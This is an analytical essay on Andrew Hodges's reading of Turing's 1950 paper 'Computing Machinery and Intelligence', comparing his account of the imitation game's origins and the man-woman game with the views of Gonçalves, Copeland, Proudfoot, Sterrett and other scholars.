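# Andrew Hodges's reading of Turing's 1950 paper and the imitation game

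## Turing's 1950 paper and Hodges's writings on it

In October 1950 the philosophical journal *Mind* published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954). Turing had given computation its modern definition in 1936 and headed the work on German naval ciphers during the Second World War, and he now looked after the software of an early computer at Manchester University. Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with what he called the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions two hidden players by text alone, and one of them, a machine, tries to pass as the other. People now call the game the Turing test when they use it to judge whether a machine is intelligent.

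Andrew Hodges, a mathematician and Turing's biographer, has written about the paper since 1983 and makes three main claims about it. The first is that the imitation game grew out of a problem in mathematical logic. Gödel's 1931 theorem seemed to show that human mathematicians can see truths no machine could reach. Turing replied that mathematicians make mistakes, so a fair contest must allow the machine to make them too. In *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, Hodges (2008) treats the imitation game as that reply with some "dramatic detail" added. The second claim is that Turing opened the paper badly, with a game that has no machine and in which a man tries to make the interrogator take him for a woman. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Alan Turing*, Hodges calls this game "a poor analogy" that led some readers to misunderstand the test. The third claim is that Turing's confidence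 in machine intelligence peaked in 1950 and weakened in the talks and articles that followed.

### The rules of the game

Turing starts from the question "Can machines think?" and drops it within a paragraph. He points out that if the answer depended on what people ordinarily mean by "machine" and "think", we would have to find it with an opinion poll, which he calls absurd. He replaces the question with one in less ambiguous words, based on a game for three people.

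Player A is a man, player B is a woman, and player C, the interrogator, may be either. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to cause a wrong answer, while B tries to help the interrogator. Turing thinks B's best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Adding "I am the woman, don't listen to him!" wouldn't help her, because the man can type the same words. In Turing's example, the interrogator asks X about the length of X's hair. If X is the man, he might claim that his hair is shingled, with strands about nine inches long.

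Turing then asks what will happen when a machine takes the part of A, and whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as in the game between a man and a woman. These questions replace "Can machines think?" Some pages later he restates the game with a computer as A and a man as B, and readers have argued ever since over whether the machine must pass as a woman or simply as a human being.

The players should type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter (a typewriter that sends its text along a wire), so that tones of voice give nothing away. The link is also meant to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, any more than he would penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator may ask about almost anything. In Turing's specimen answers, the player declines to write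 a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, pleading no gift for poetry, and finds a checkmate after a fifteen-second pause. Asked for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, the player waits half a minute and gives 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges treats the slip as part of the imitation. Turing's text supports this reading, because he later says that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

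### Computers and the limits of computation

Turing admits only digital computers to the game. He spends about six of the paper's 28 pages arguing that this restriction is not drastic, although it appears to be.

Turing explains the digital computer by comparing it to a human computer, a clerk who calculates by following a rule book exactly. The machine has a store, which replaces the clerk's paper and rule book, a unit that carries out single operations, and a control that takes the instructions in the right order. The instructions are kept in the store as numbers. In Turing's example, 6809430217 means that the machine should add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The last two digits, 17, specify the operation.

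The theory behind this was Turing's own work of 1936. To define exactly what counts as a step-by-step method, he imagined a machine with a paper tape marked off in squares. The machine reads the symbol on a square, prints or erases, and moves left or right, following a finite table of behaviour at every step. Whatever such a machine can work out is *computable*. Hodges's encyclopedia entry gives a very simple example, a machine that prints the digit 1, moves to the right and repeats this for ever. It computes the decimal 0.1111…, and a machine with a longer table can compute π.

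Turing proved that most infinite decimals have no table, and that some clear questions have no method that answers them in every case.

1. Put all the possible tables in a list, and suppose that some machine could decide, for each table, whether it prints an endless decimal.
2. With its help, build a new machine that goes through the tables that do. From the first it works out the first digit and prints a different one, from the second it works out the second digit and prints a different one, and so on.
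3. The new machine prints an endless decimal, so its own table must stand somewhere among the others, say in the hundredth place.
4. Its hundredth digit must then differ from itself, which is impossible. No machine can make the decision that step 1 supposed.

The same 1936 work contained a more encouraging discovery, the *universal machine*, a single machine that can do the work of any other computing machine when given that machine's instructions. Software that makes one computer behave like another is a familiar example. No such computers existed in 1936, and Hodges stresses that the modern computer, which stores its programs as data, came out of this theory.

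In the 1950 paper, Turing used a simpler model, the *discrete-state machine*, which moves in separate steps between a finite number of distinct states. His example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. These rules describe the machine completely, so anyone who knows its present state and the lever's movements can predict everything it will do. The Manchester computer was also a discrete-state machine, with about 2 to the power 165,000 states.

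A table can describe any discrete-state machine completely, so a digital computer with enough storage and speed can follow the table and behave in the same way. Turing says that an interrogator in the imitation game could not tell the computer from the original machine. A question about discrete-state machines in general is therefore equivalent to a question about one particular computer with a suitable program. Hodges regards this as the centre of the paper. If thinking amounts to the working of some discrete-state machine, then a programmed computer can reproduce it, even if the brain is not built like a computer. The conclusion depends on that premise, and Hodges says in his encyclopedia entry that Turing put the premise forward more as a hypothesis, "even a manifesto", than as something argued in detail.

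Gödel's theorem threatens that hypothesis. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if it never yields a contradiction. Gödel showed how to write, for any such system, a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". A consistent system cannot prove this sentence, so the sentence is true. A computer works by rules, but a person who follows this reasoning seems to have grasped something beyond the system's rules.

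### The forecast, the objections and the child machine

About a third of the way through the paper, Turing predicts that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ could be programmed to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The interrogator would then be wrong at least three times in ten, compared with five in ten for someone tossing a coin.

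The storage figure, 10⁹ binary digits, is about six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester machine. Web copies often lose the superscript and print "109", as Hodges's own essay does. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, a page on Hodges's website, gives 10¹⁰ instead, which in Turing's paper is the lowest estimate for the whole brain, not the requirement for playing the game.

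Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He called all of this conjecture, and defended conjectures as useful guides to research. Hodges likewise writes on the website page that Turing did not see the idea as a dogma. This is somewhat at odds with the essay, where he calls 1950 the peak of Turing's "dogmatism".

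The longest part of the paper answers nine objections:

1. *Theological.* Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to human beings and not to machines.
2. *Heads in the sand.* Thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope they are impossible.
3. *Mathematical.* Gödel's theorem and related results, Turing's own among them, show that there are things machines cannot do.
4. *Consciousness.* A machine that writes a sonnet does not think unless it feels something and knows what it has written, as the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949.
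5. *Various disabilities.* No machine will ever be kind, fall in love, make mistakes or enjoy strawberries and cream.
6. *Lady Lovelace's.* A machine originates nothing and does only what we know how to order it to do, a remark Ada Lovelace made about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine.
7. *Continuity in the nervous system.* Nerves do not work in separate steps, so a discrete-state machine cannot mimic them.
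8. *Informality of behaviour.* No set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance, so people are not machines.
9. *Extra-sensory perception.* A telepathic human player could beat any computer at guessing cards. Turing took this seriously, because he thought the statistical evidence for telepathy overwhelming.

Turing admits that he has no very convincing positive argument for his view, and offers a plan of work instead. He can write about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimates that sixty people working at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He suggests that it would be quicker to program a child's mind and educate it. He hopes that a newborn mind is something like a blank notebook, with "rather little mechanism" in it, and therefore easy to program. The experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, alter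 it and try again. This would resemble evolution by mutation and selection, but it would be faster because the experimenter could look for the cause of a weakness. Part of the teaching would use punishment signals, which make the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and reward signals, which make it more likely to. Turing had tried this on a small machine, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

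At the end of the paper, Turing considers whether to start machines on an abstract activity such as chess or to give them good sense organs and teach them English, and he recommends trying both. Hodges reads this more broadly, as endorsing both explicit programming and machine learning. The paper does discuss both of those methods, but the choice in its closing lines is narrower.

### Hodges and his texts

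Hodges completed his doctorate in 1975 under the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. His thesis was on twistor theory, Penrose's proposal for describing space and time with a new geometry. Twistor theory has remained his main research subject. He taught mathematics at Oxford from 1986 and became an emeritus fellow in October 2016, according to Wadham College's *Andrew Hodges*. The publisher Penguin traces his interest in Turing partly to mathematics and partly to the gay liberation movement of the 1970s. Turing was gay, and a court convicted him for it in 1952. Hodges decided in 1977 that only a full-length biography of Turing would be adequate.

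*Alan Turing: The Enigma* appeared in the autumn of 1983. Later editions, up to 2014, have new prefaces but keep the main text. In the book, Hodges read the 1950 paper in light of doubts he saw in Turing about where to draw the line between thinking and living.

Hodges's view then shifted. From 1989 Penrose argued in a series of books that the human mind does something no computer can do, basing his case on Gödel's theorem and quantum mechanics. Hodges's short book *Turing: a natural philosopher* followed in 1997. He says on *Alan Turing*, his web page about the book, that Penrose's books prompted its new account of how Turing's ideas developed. In *Twistor Diagrams*, he also describes Penrose's theory of uncomputability in physics as the link between his own two fields of work. This connection gives readers some reason for care, since Gödel and quantum mechanics are also the two subjects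 on which Hodges finds Turing least secure.

Most of the remaining texts date from around 2002. In *My publications on Alan Turing*, Hodges records that he was invited to write the Stanford Encyclopedia entry in 1999, that it first appeared in 2002, and that he updated it in 2013. He also submitted the essay "Alan Turing and the Turing Test" in 2002, for a collection called *Parsing the Turing Test*. Hodges dates the collection to 2008, while its publisher, Springer, dates it to 2009. Apart from slight revisions, the essay comes from the same period as the encyclopedia entry and shares much of its argument. Hodges's website has run since 1995, and he is now using it to update the biography chapter by chapter. In *Update to Alan Turing*, in a preface headed "Forty Years On", he calls the 1983 narrative still reliable but warns that its notes are no guide to current scholarship.

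The order of these texts matters for the claim about Gödel. Hodges writes in the essay that Turing decided, probably in about 1941, that computable processes could account for everything the mind does. He cites his texts of 1997 and 2002 for this, not the biography.

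## Why Turing devised the game and what passing it would show

Hodges traces the imitation game back to 1936. Turing's tape machine of that year already imitated a person, since he modelled it on a clerk doing a calculation. The squares on the tape came from a child's exercise book, and the machine's finite set of conditions corresponded to the clerk's "states of mind". Hodges basically accepts the account in which Turing regarded the mind as a machine from the start and spent the next fourteen years working out the consequences, but he adjusts it. The states of mind in the 1936 paper belong to someone following a definite method, and Turing did not discuss imagination or initiative there. He later extended the idea to all thinking, and Hodges tries to establish when.

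### Intuition, chess and codebreaking

At Princeton, between 1936 and 1938, Turing studied what the mind does when it is not following a rule. His doctoral thesis starts from statements that mathematicians can see are true but that a given formal system cannot prove. Turing added such a statement to the system as a new axiom. The stronger system has an unprovable statement of its own, so he could repeat the step to build ever stronger systems. He called recognizing these truths "intuition". He also introduced the "oracle", an imaginary device that answers, by unspecified means, questions that no machine can answer.

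In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges warns against equating the oracle with a human faculty, because the oracle would answer questions that no person could. But he finds that Turing accepted intuition uncritically in these years and didn't say what the brain does when a person has an intuition. Turing therefore seems to have left open the possibility that the mind takes steps no machine can.

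After the war, Turing no longer left the question open. Hodges places the change "probably in about 1941". By then the immediate crisis over Enigma, the German cipher machine, had passed, and Turing was discussing chess-playing machines with his colleagues at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. In their secret work, mechanical methods were already outdoing human intuition at some tasks. Hodges finds two further clues to the date in Turing's 1948 report. Turing quoted a Dorothy Sayers book that he had been reading at Bletchley in 1941, and he wrote that machines had done only very straightforward jobs up to 1940.

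Hodges infers the date of 1941. He says that Turing wrote very little about his own intellectual development and left no direct answer. The clues show what Turing was reading, building and talking about, but none of them shows him giving up intuition. Hodges also suggests that Turing learned from new work on the brain, but the paper he names, by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, was not published until 1943. It described nerve cells as logical elements. The documents support a change at some point between the 1938 thesis and the first reports after the war. Hodges is more careful in his encyclopedia entry than in the essay, saying only that Turing appears to have emerged in 1945 with the conviction that computable operations were enough.

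### Fair play and Gödel's theorem

In 1946 Turing submitted a design for an electronic computer to the National Physical Laboratory, and in it he asked whether the machine could play chess. He thought it could easily play badly. Good chess needs intelligence, and he saw signs that the machine could display some "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". Hodges remarks that nobody reading the report could have made sense of these mistakes. Turing explained them in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, where he took up an argument against intelligent machines based on Gödel's theorem:

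1. A machine that answers mathematical questions follows a fixed set of rules.
2. For any such set of rules, there is a question that the machine answers wrongly or never answers.
3. A human mathematician can see the right answer to every such question.
4. Therefore human mathematicians can do something that no machine can do.

The second premise is a theorem. Turing sketches a version of it in the 1950 paper for machines that answer yes or no, and it can be proved as follows. For any such machine M, we can build a second machine N that responds to every question by first asking M, "Will N ever answer yes?" and then giving the opposite of M's answer. If M answers yes, N always answers no, and if M answers no, N answers yes, so M is wrong in both cases. If M never answers, N never answers either, so the right answer was no and M failed to give it.

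Turing attacked the third premise. Mathematicians make blunders, especially when they try new techniques, so we can't assume that they would get every such question right. A machine that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give none, so it can't answer every question correctly, but no mathematician does that either. Turing therefore asked for fair play for machines, which meant letting them give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. The theorems set no limit on how much intelligence a machine may display if it "makes no pretence at infallibility".

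This reply blocks the inference from Gödel's theorem to human superiority over machines, but it doesn't establish that a mathematician is a machine. Hodges doesn't separate these points in his essay, where he says that mathematicians can do no more than follow an algorithm, because their brains are discrete-state machines. That claim is the point in dispute, and Turing's reply doesn't assume it. The reply does depend on human error being relevant, which Penrose denies.

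Hodges writes that fair play "was essentially the idea of the imitation game". The two ideas do resemble each other, since in both Turing compares the machine with a fallible person, not a perfect reasoner. But the passage Hodges quotes from the lecture has no hidden players and no interrogator, which Turing introduced a year later in a different context.

### The chess experiment of 1948

In 1948 Turing wrote a report for the National Physical Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, which was not published in his lifetime. He divided intelligence into "discipline", the exact obedience to instructions that a universal machine already has, and "initiative". Hodges sees initiative as the successor to the intuition of 1938, except that Turing now looked for it among computable processes. Turing proposed to get it from methods that nobody had planned in detail, including networks of simple components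 that a teacher could train and a "genetical or evolutionary search". He wanted to run these as programs on a computer, leave the system alone for a while and then break in, like an inspector of schools, to check its progress.

Near the end of the report, Turing described an experiment with three people. A and C are rather poor chess players. B operates a "paper machine", working out chess moves by following written rules with pencil and paper. C sits in another room and plays a game against either A or the paper machine, and may find it quite difficult to tell which. Turing said he had carried out a rougher version himself.

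The experiment has a concealed machine, a human rival and a judge, which makes it a much closer precursor of the imitation game than the 1947 lecture. Turing used it to illustrate a remark about how people come to regard something as intelligent, not as an answer to Gödel. Hodges's essay discusses the report but leaves out the experiment, and this omission weakens his statement that the 1950 game merely added dramatic detail to fair play.

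Turing returns to Gödel's theorem in the 1950 paper, as the third of nine objections. Hodges thinks that Turing dealt with it "rather more weakly" than before. He doesn't say why, but comparing the two texts suggests a reason. In 1950 Turing first points out that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of the limits the theorem places on machines. He then concedes that this is too quick, because we do feel superior when we catch a machine with a question it can't answer correctly. He replies that we make too many mistakes ourselves to be very pleased, and that we have beaten only one machine, while another might be cleverer.

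In the 1950 paper, Turing treats human error as a reason for modesty. In 1947 he had used it more precisely, to argue that the theorems behind the mathematical objection don't limit a machine that is allowed to make mistakes, but he does not repeat that argument in 1950. He does say that most people who hold the objection would accept the imitation game as a basis for discussion. This fits Hodges's account, though Turing never says that the game grew out of the objection.

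### The disputes of 1949

The historian Bernardo Gonçalves gives a different account in *Can machines think?*, in which Turing wrote the paper to answer three critics. Douglas Hartree, a physicist and computer pioneer, had objected to the phrase "electronic brain" since November 1946. In a book of June 1949, he supported his case with the remark by Lady Lovelace that Turing addressed as the sixth objection in his paper. Jefferson gave his lecture the same month, demanding that a machine write a sonnet from feeling. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher at Manchester, helped organise a seminar there on the mind and the computing machine, held on 27 October 1949.

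There is strong evidence that Jefferson's lecture influenced the paper. Turing quoted the lecture in the paper and answered it with an imagined oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet. His copy of the lecture survives, with pencil marks beside the demand for a sonnet and beside a description of Descartes's 1637 proposal to tell people from machines by talking to them.

Gonçalves also credits Polanyi with Turing's move from chess to conversation. Until 1949 Turing used chess as his main example. In the 1948 report he judged learning languages more impressive, as the most human of the possible activities, but thought it might depend too much on sense organs and movement. Gonçalves infers that Turing changed his mind after Polanyi dismissed chess as a game whose rules one can specify completely. This inference is less secure, because Polanyi made the remark about chess in a 1958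 book and Gonçalves assumes he had also made it at the seminar. Turing had also not given up chess, since he still recommended it as a starting point at the end of the 1950 paper.

Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and only doctoral student, similarly described the paper as "propaganda" in an essay published in 1996. He said it was meant to persuade philosophers, mathematicians and scientists that computers were more than calculating engines. He recalled that Turing wrote it quickly and with enjoyment, and read passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Gandy was remembering this more than forty years later, but his account fits the paper itself, in which Turing describes two of his paragraphs as "recitations tending to produce belief".

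In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) concludes from this setting that Turing did not design the game as a practical trial. He finds four pairs of hidden players in Turing's paper: a man and a woman, a machine and a woman, a machine and a man, and two machines. He compares this with the physicist Ernst Mach's method of thought experiment, which is to vary the conditions in the mind and see whether anything changes abruptly. In Mach's example, we imagine a stone falling from greater and greater heights. It would be odd if the stone suddenly lost its tendency to fall at some height, so we come to think of the moon as falling too. In Turing's game, we already know that a man can imitate a woman in writing and that one digital machine can imitate another, but whether a machine can imitate a person is still an open question.

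This explains why Turing was so careless about the details of the game. But he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this as a call to start research on learning machines. It may be that too, but Turing had given a percentage and a time limit, and he seems to have expected somebody to play the game eventually.

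Hodges mostly explains why Turing thought a fallible human being was the right standard for a machine, and Gonçalves mostly explains why the 1950 paper includes sonnets, conversation and those particular objections. Each history also contains evidence for the other. Hodges says that Polanyi encouraged Turing to publish. Gonçalves acknowledges that Turing had answered the Gödel argument in 1947, and reports that Polanyi opened the October seminar with it. According to Polanyi's later account, Turing showed at the seminar that a machine could go on constructing Gödel's unprovable sentences and adopting them as axioms. Polanyi traced this back to Turing's 1938 thesis. Turing was therefore still dealing with Gödel's theorem within months of the paper.

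Hodges and Gonçalves disagree about how much the events of 1949 contributed to the game. If Gonçalves is right about Jefferson, the game's conversational form was part of Turing's answer to a critic, and Hodges undervalues it when he calls it dramatic detail. But the critics of 1949 cannot have given Turing the idea of a judge who tries to detect a hidden machine, because he had already tried it with chess.

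### Is the game a definition of thinking?

Hodges's biography says that Turing introduced an "operational definition" of thinking or intelligence, a phrase that has drawn more criticism than Hodges's chronology. Under such a definition, a machine thinks if and only if it passes the test. John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, two founders of research on artificial intelligence, had already described Turing's test as a definition in 1956 and praised it for being operational.

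Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers in *The Essential Turing* (2004), replies that Turing offered no definition. Turing calls the game a "criterion" in the 1950 paper, and he grants there that a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine could fail the test, so passing may be sufficient for thinking but cannot be necessary. Copeland compares passing to breathing spontaneously, which shows that a person is alive, although a person can be alive without it. In a 1952 BBC discussion, Turing said that he did not want to define thinking, and that if he had to he could only call it "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

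The opening of the 1950 paper bears Copeland out, since Turing replaces his first question there "instead of attempting such a definition".

The distinction matters for a famous objection that McCarthy and Shannon raised. A hypothetical machine that stored a suitable reply to every conversation possible within the time limit would pass just by looking up its answers, though it presumably wouldn't think. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so this one imaginary machine is enough to refute it. A criterion for real machines is safer, because the number of possible conversations is astronomical and no actual computer could store and search them all. When Max Newman, who directed the Manchester computing laboratory, raised a similar point about chess in the 1952 discussion, Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty.

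The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that passing the test is inductive evidence of thinking rather than a definition of it. We attribute thought to other people because it explains what they do, and a machine's success in a rigorous test could support the same kind of theory about its inner processes. Further evidence could overturn that conclusion, for example if the machine played badly the next day or turned out to be looking up its answers.

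Diane Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, rejects Hodges's definition and Moor's proposal. She relies on the remark that Turing illustrated with the chess experiment. He called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, so one person may see intelligence in a machine while another, who has found out its rules, sees none. On Proudfoot's view, intelligence depends partly on our response, so there is no fact wholly independent of that response for the test to give evidence of.

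Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, compares intelligence with colour. On one theory, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. She reads Turing as holding that a computer thinks if, in the actual world and in a game with unrestricted questions, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator. This would explain why the interrogator's verdict decides the game, and why the machine has to deceive someone rather than solve a set of problems. She adds that in 1952 Turing accepted Newman's description of the test, under which nobody may look behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method. This is hard to reconcile with Moor's view that the test is a way of learning about inner processes.

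Proudfoot's reading relies heavily on the 1948 remark, which concerns the extent to which we *regard* something as intelligent. A psychologist could accept the remark and still hold that some of our judgements are mistaken. Turing also gave the thing's own properties an equal part in the judgement, and he did not repeat the phrase "emotional concept" in the 1950 paper. The remark is good evidence against a purely behavioural definition, but weaker evidence for a complete theory of what intelligence is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still lists the behaviourist, inductive and response-based accounts as three rival explanations of why Turing replaced his first question with the game.

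### Judging other minds from outside

Hodges's later texts are more careful than the biography. In the essay he says that the game "lent definiteness" to the idea of being as intelligent as a human. In the encyclopedia entry he says that Turing wanted a "criterion in terms of external observation alone", and that a computer which wins must be credited with intelligence. Copeland's objection doesn't apply to either statement, because both are consistent with a machine that thinks but fails the game. Proudfoot's objection still partly applies, because she thinks the observer's reaction helps to make the machine intelligent and doesn't only reveal that it is. The old phrase also remains in the 2014 edition of the biography, from which Proudfoot quotes it.

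Hodges adds that Turing justified the criterion by comparing it with how we judge each other. We can tell that other people think only by observing them from the outside, so fair play requires us to judge machines in the same way. Turing makes this argument in the 1950 paper's reply to Jefferson. He points out that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. Each of us could then believe that he alone thinks. Turing says we usually avoid arguing about this forever by keeping to "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

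Hodges's summary differs from this in two ways. He applies the words "fair play" to the argument, although in the 1947 passage they concern a machine's right to make mistakes. He also turns a convention into a judgement based on observation. We extend the convention to other people without testing them, but a machine has to answer questions first. Turing's comparison with an oral examination fits the game better, because examiners use one to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion", so a human being also has to show understanding by answering questions.

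## Whether the man-woman game matters

Turing opened the 1950 paper with a man trying to pass as a woman, though he could have introduced the imitation game with an oral examination or his 1948 chess experiment. Hodges has objected to this choice since 1983. In his biography of Turing, he calls the "sexual guessing game" a "red herring" and one of the few passages that Turing did not express "with perfect lucidity". Gonçalves quotes these words as a sign that Hodges struggles with Turing's text because he prefers his own essayistic ideas.

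### Hodges's objection

Hodges gives his reasons most fully on his website, in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook. He argues that the man-woman game undermines the principle that a computer which wins must count as intelligent, because a man who wins has not proved that he is a woman. Someone who imitated a strong chess player well enough to win games would be a strong chess player, but a man who typed convincing answers about his hair would not become a woman. Hodges calls the opening game a "bad analogy" because imitation is "as good as the real thing" for intelligence but not for sex.

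Hodges also thinks the man-woman game distracts readers from the purpose of the text link. Turing meant the link to isolate intelligence, but in this game the interrogator has to work out the players' sex.

Hodges's second complaint is about how Turing worded the rules. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that Turing's "loose wording" on page 434 led some writers to suppose, wrongly, that the machine has to imitate a man imitating a woman. This complaint is independent of the first, because the man-woman game could be a poor analogy whether or not those writers misread the rules.

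Hodges thinks the passage adds nothing to Turing's argument, but he enjoys parts of it and thinks it reveals something about Turing. On the website he enjoys the paper's "camp humour", which he connects with Turing's gay identity. In the encyclopedia he suggests that the confusion reflects how much Turing wanted to include in human intelligence, and he sees "a delight in the Wildean reversal of roles". He adds that Turing's friends knew him as a man in whom intelligence, humour and sex often mingled.

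### What the machine has to imitate

Hodges holds the standard reading, in which the machine must pass as a human of either sex. Reference works mostly present the game this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, a separate entry from Hodges's, describes a person, a machine and an interrogator who must work out which is which. The philosopher Amy Kind, in *Computing Machinery and Sexual Difference*, lists five works from 1994 to 2008 that favour the gendered reading, in which the machine takes the man's place and must pass as a woman.

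Saul Traiger (2000), in *Making the right identification in the Turing test*, rejects the standard reading. In a passage Kind quotes, he argues that substituting one player for another presupposes that the game stays the same. The man had to make the interrogator believe that he was the woman, so the machine must do the same. Judith Genova likewise saw no reason to change the basic question of the game, but in her version the machine imitates the man while the interrogator still tries to tell the sexes apart. Hodges's description of the mistake fits Genova's version but not Traiger's, in which the machine imitates a woman directly, as the man did.

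Traiger and the AI researchers Patrick Hayes, Kenneth Ford and Douglas Lenat all stressed that, under the gendered reading, an interrogator who believes the players are a man and a woman won't look for a machine or ask questions that would expose one.

Turing's wording when he introduces the machine supports these writers. On page 434 he asks what will happen when "a machine takes the part of A in this game", without announcing a new aim. He then asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly "as often" as in the game between a man and a woman, so he needs the man's results for comparison.

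The words "as often" matter on the standard reading too. Proudfoot adopts that reading, but she still holds that the machine does well enough if it passes as a human at least as often as the man passes as a woman. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, also explains the scoring by the man-woman game. Hodges therefore goes too far when he calls that game "irrelevant". It supplied a standard of success, at least until page 442, where Turing's forecast uses a fixed percentage instead of the man's results.

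Nearly everything after page 434, however, favours Hodges's view of what the machine must imitate. The sample questions about a sonnet, a sum and a chess position would not help anyone tell a woman from a man. On page 435 Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give answers "that would naturally be given by a man". Kind points out that if the machine had to pass as a woman, we would expect Turing to recommend a woman's answers. She calls such passages strongly suggestive but not decisive. Genova's version fits the page 435 passage no better, because a man posing as a woman would not give the answers he would naturally give.

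The passage makes sense if "man" means a human being, and Turing did use the word that way. On the same page he excludes "men born in the usual manner" from the machines, and he must have meant to exclude women too. On page 443 he uses both senses in successive sentences, writing that thinking is a function of "man's immortal soul" and then that God has given a soul "to every man and woman".

On page 442 Turing restates his question with a computer as A and "the part of B being taken by a man". If "man" here means a human being, the standard reading follows. If it means a male, the game no longer includes a woman, and the machine presumably has to pass as a man. A defender of the gendered reading could reply that both players now pose as women, but then B would be deceiving the interrogator, and Turing had given B the job of helping.

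Page 448 is even harder to reconcile with the gendered reading. Turing considers the claim that an interrogator could "distinguish the machine from the man" by setting them sums. He replies that the machine would make deliberate mistakes, but he doesn't object to this description of the interrogator's task. Here the interrogator knows that one player is a machine, contrary to what Traiger and the others stressed.

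"Loose wording" is a fair description on either reading, because both require Turing to have changed the game without telling the reader. The change comes as soon as he introduces the machine on the standard reading, and a page or more later on the gendered one.

### Comparing the machine's success with the man's

The philosopher Susan Sterrett defends the opening game without relying on what Turing meant. In *Turing's two tests for intelligence*, Sterrett (2000) argued that Turing's paper contains two tests, which he presented as equivalent although they are not. She claims that the one on page 434 is better. Twenty years later, in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*, she repeated that she makes no claim about which test he had in mind, although Kind counts her among the supporters of the gendered reading. She even finds it very plausible, following a suggestion by Colin Allen,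 that the "man" on page 442 is a human being of either sex.

In that test a man plays some rounds against a woman, a machine plays other rounds against a woman, and the interrogator always tries to pick out the woman. We compare how often the man and the machine each fool the interrogator, not the answers they give. Suppose, with invented figures, that the man succeeds in 40 rounds out of 100 and the machine in 44. The machine has done at least as well as the man. With sharper interrogators the man might succeed in 10 rounds and the machine in 11, and the result would be the same. The standard test measures only the machine's success rate, which falls as the interrogators improve. Sterrett considers this its main weakness.

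She also objects that the human player in the standard test only has to answer normally, so the machine has no task at which to outperform him. In the first test, the machine and the man have the same task, and either could do it better. In her example, the man succeeds 1 per cent of the time and the machine 3 per cent.

The comparison allows for the interrogator's skill only if a more skilled interrogator is equally hard on both players. An interrogator who happened to ask questions that machines answer badly would lower only the machine's rate. Sterrett claims only that the test "tends to" screen off this skill. With rates as low as 1 and 3 per cent, it would also take many hundreds of rounds to show that the difference wasn't due to chance.

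Sterrett thinks that success shows skill at impersonation, which she distinguishes from similarity to the person impersonated. Her example is a 1964 episode of the television show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claimed to be the same professional sponge diver and a panel questioned them. When a panellist asked one of the impostors for the most dangerous enemy he met while diving, he said carelessness. Pressed to name a living creature, he offered sharks and barracuda, "but nothing really". He had a good idea of what the panel would accept without knowing what a sponge diver would say, and three of the four panellists voted for him.

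A man who poses as a woman must similarly notice which of his habitual answers would give him away, suppress them and invent better ones. Sterrett says that other kinds of impersonation could also work, but that gender suits the purpose because people learn gendered ways of speaking early and thoroughly.

Hodges's objection doesn't apply to Sterrett's argument. She infers from the man's success that he has thought about his answers, not that he is a woman, and she would draw the same conclusion about a machine that succeeded as often. But a machine built from records of women's conversations would have no masculine habits to suppress, so it might succeed without the self-criticism that the man needs.

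Hodges's comparison is also uneven on his own reading of the rules. A machine that passes as a human being doesn't become one, any more than the man becomes a woman. Turing credits the machine with thinking, which human beings do. The equivalent for the man would be something the woman can do, such as talking knowledgeably about a woman's life, and a man who won regularly could presumably do that. Hodges is still right that the opening game gives the reader no reason to believe that imitating thought amounts to thinking. Turing argues for that claim later, in his reply to Jefferson.

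### Why Turing chose a man and a woman

Some writers look to Turing's life to explain the man-woman game. According to Kind, Genova held that Turing deliberately confused men, women and machines to show that no boundary was sacred, and that thinking machines might offer a way out of the strict division between the sexes. In 1996 the French philosopher Jean Lassègue went further, proposing that we read the imitation game as an "unconscious and mythical autobiography" rather than a philosophical introduction to artificial intelligence. He gave a prominent place to Turing's circumcision. Hodges quotes Lassègue on the website under the heading "Some pink herrings".

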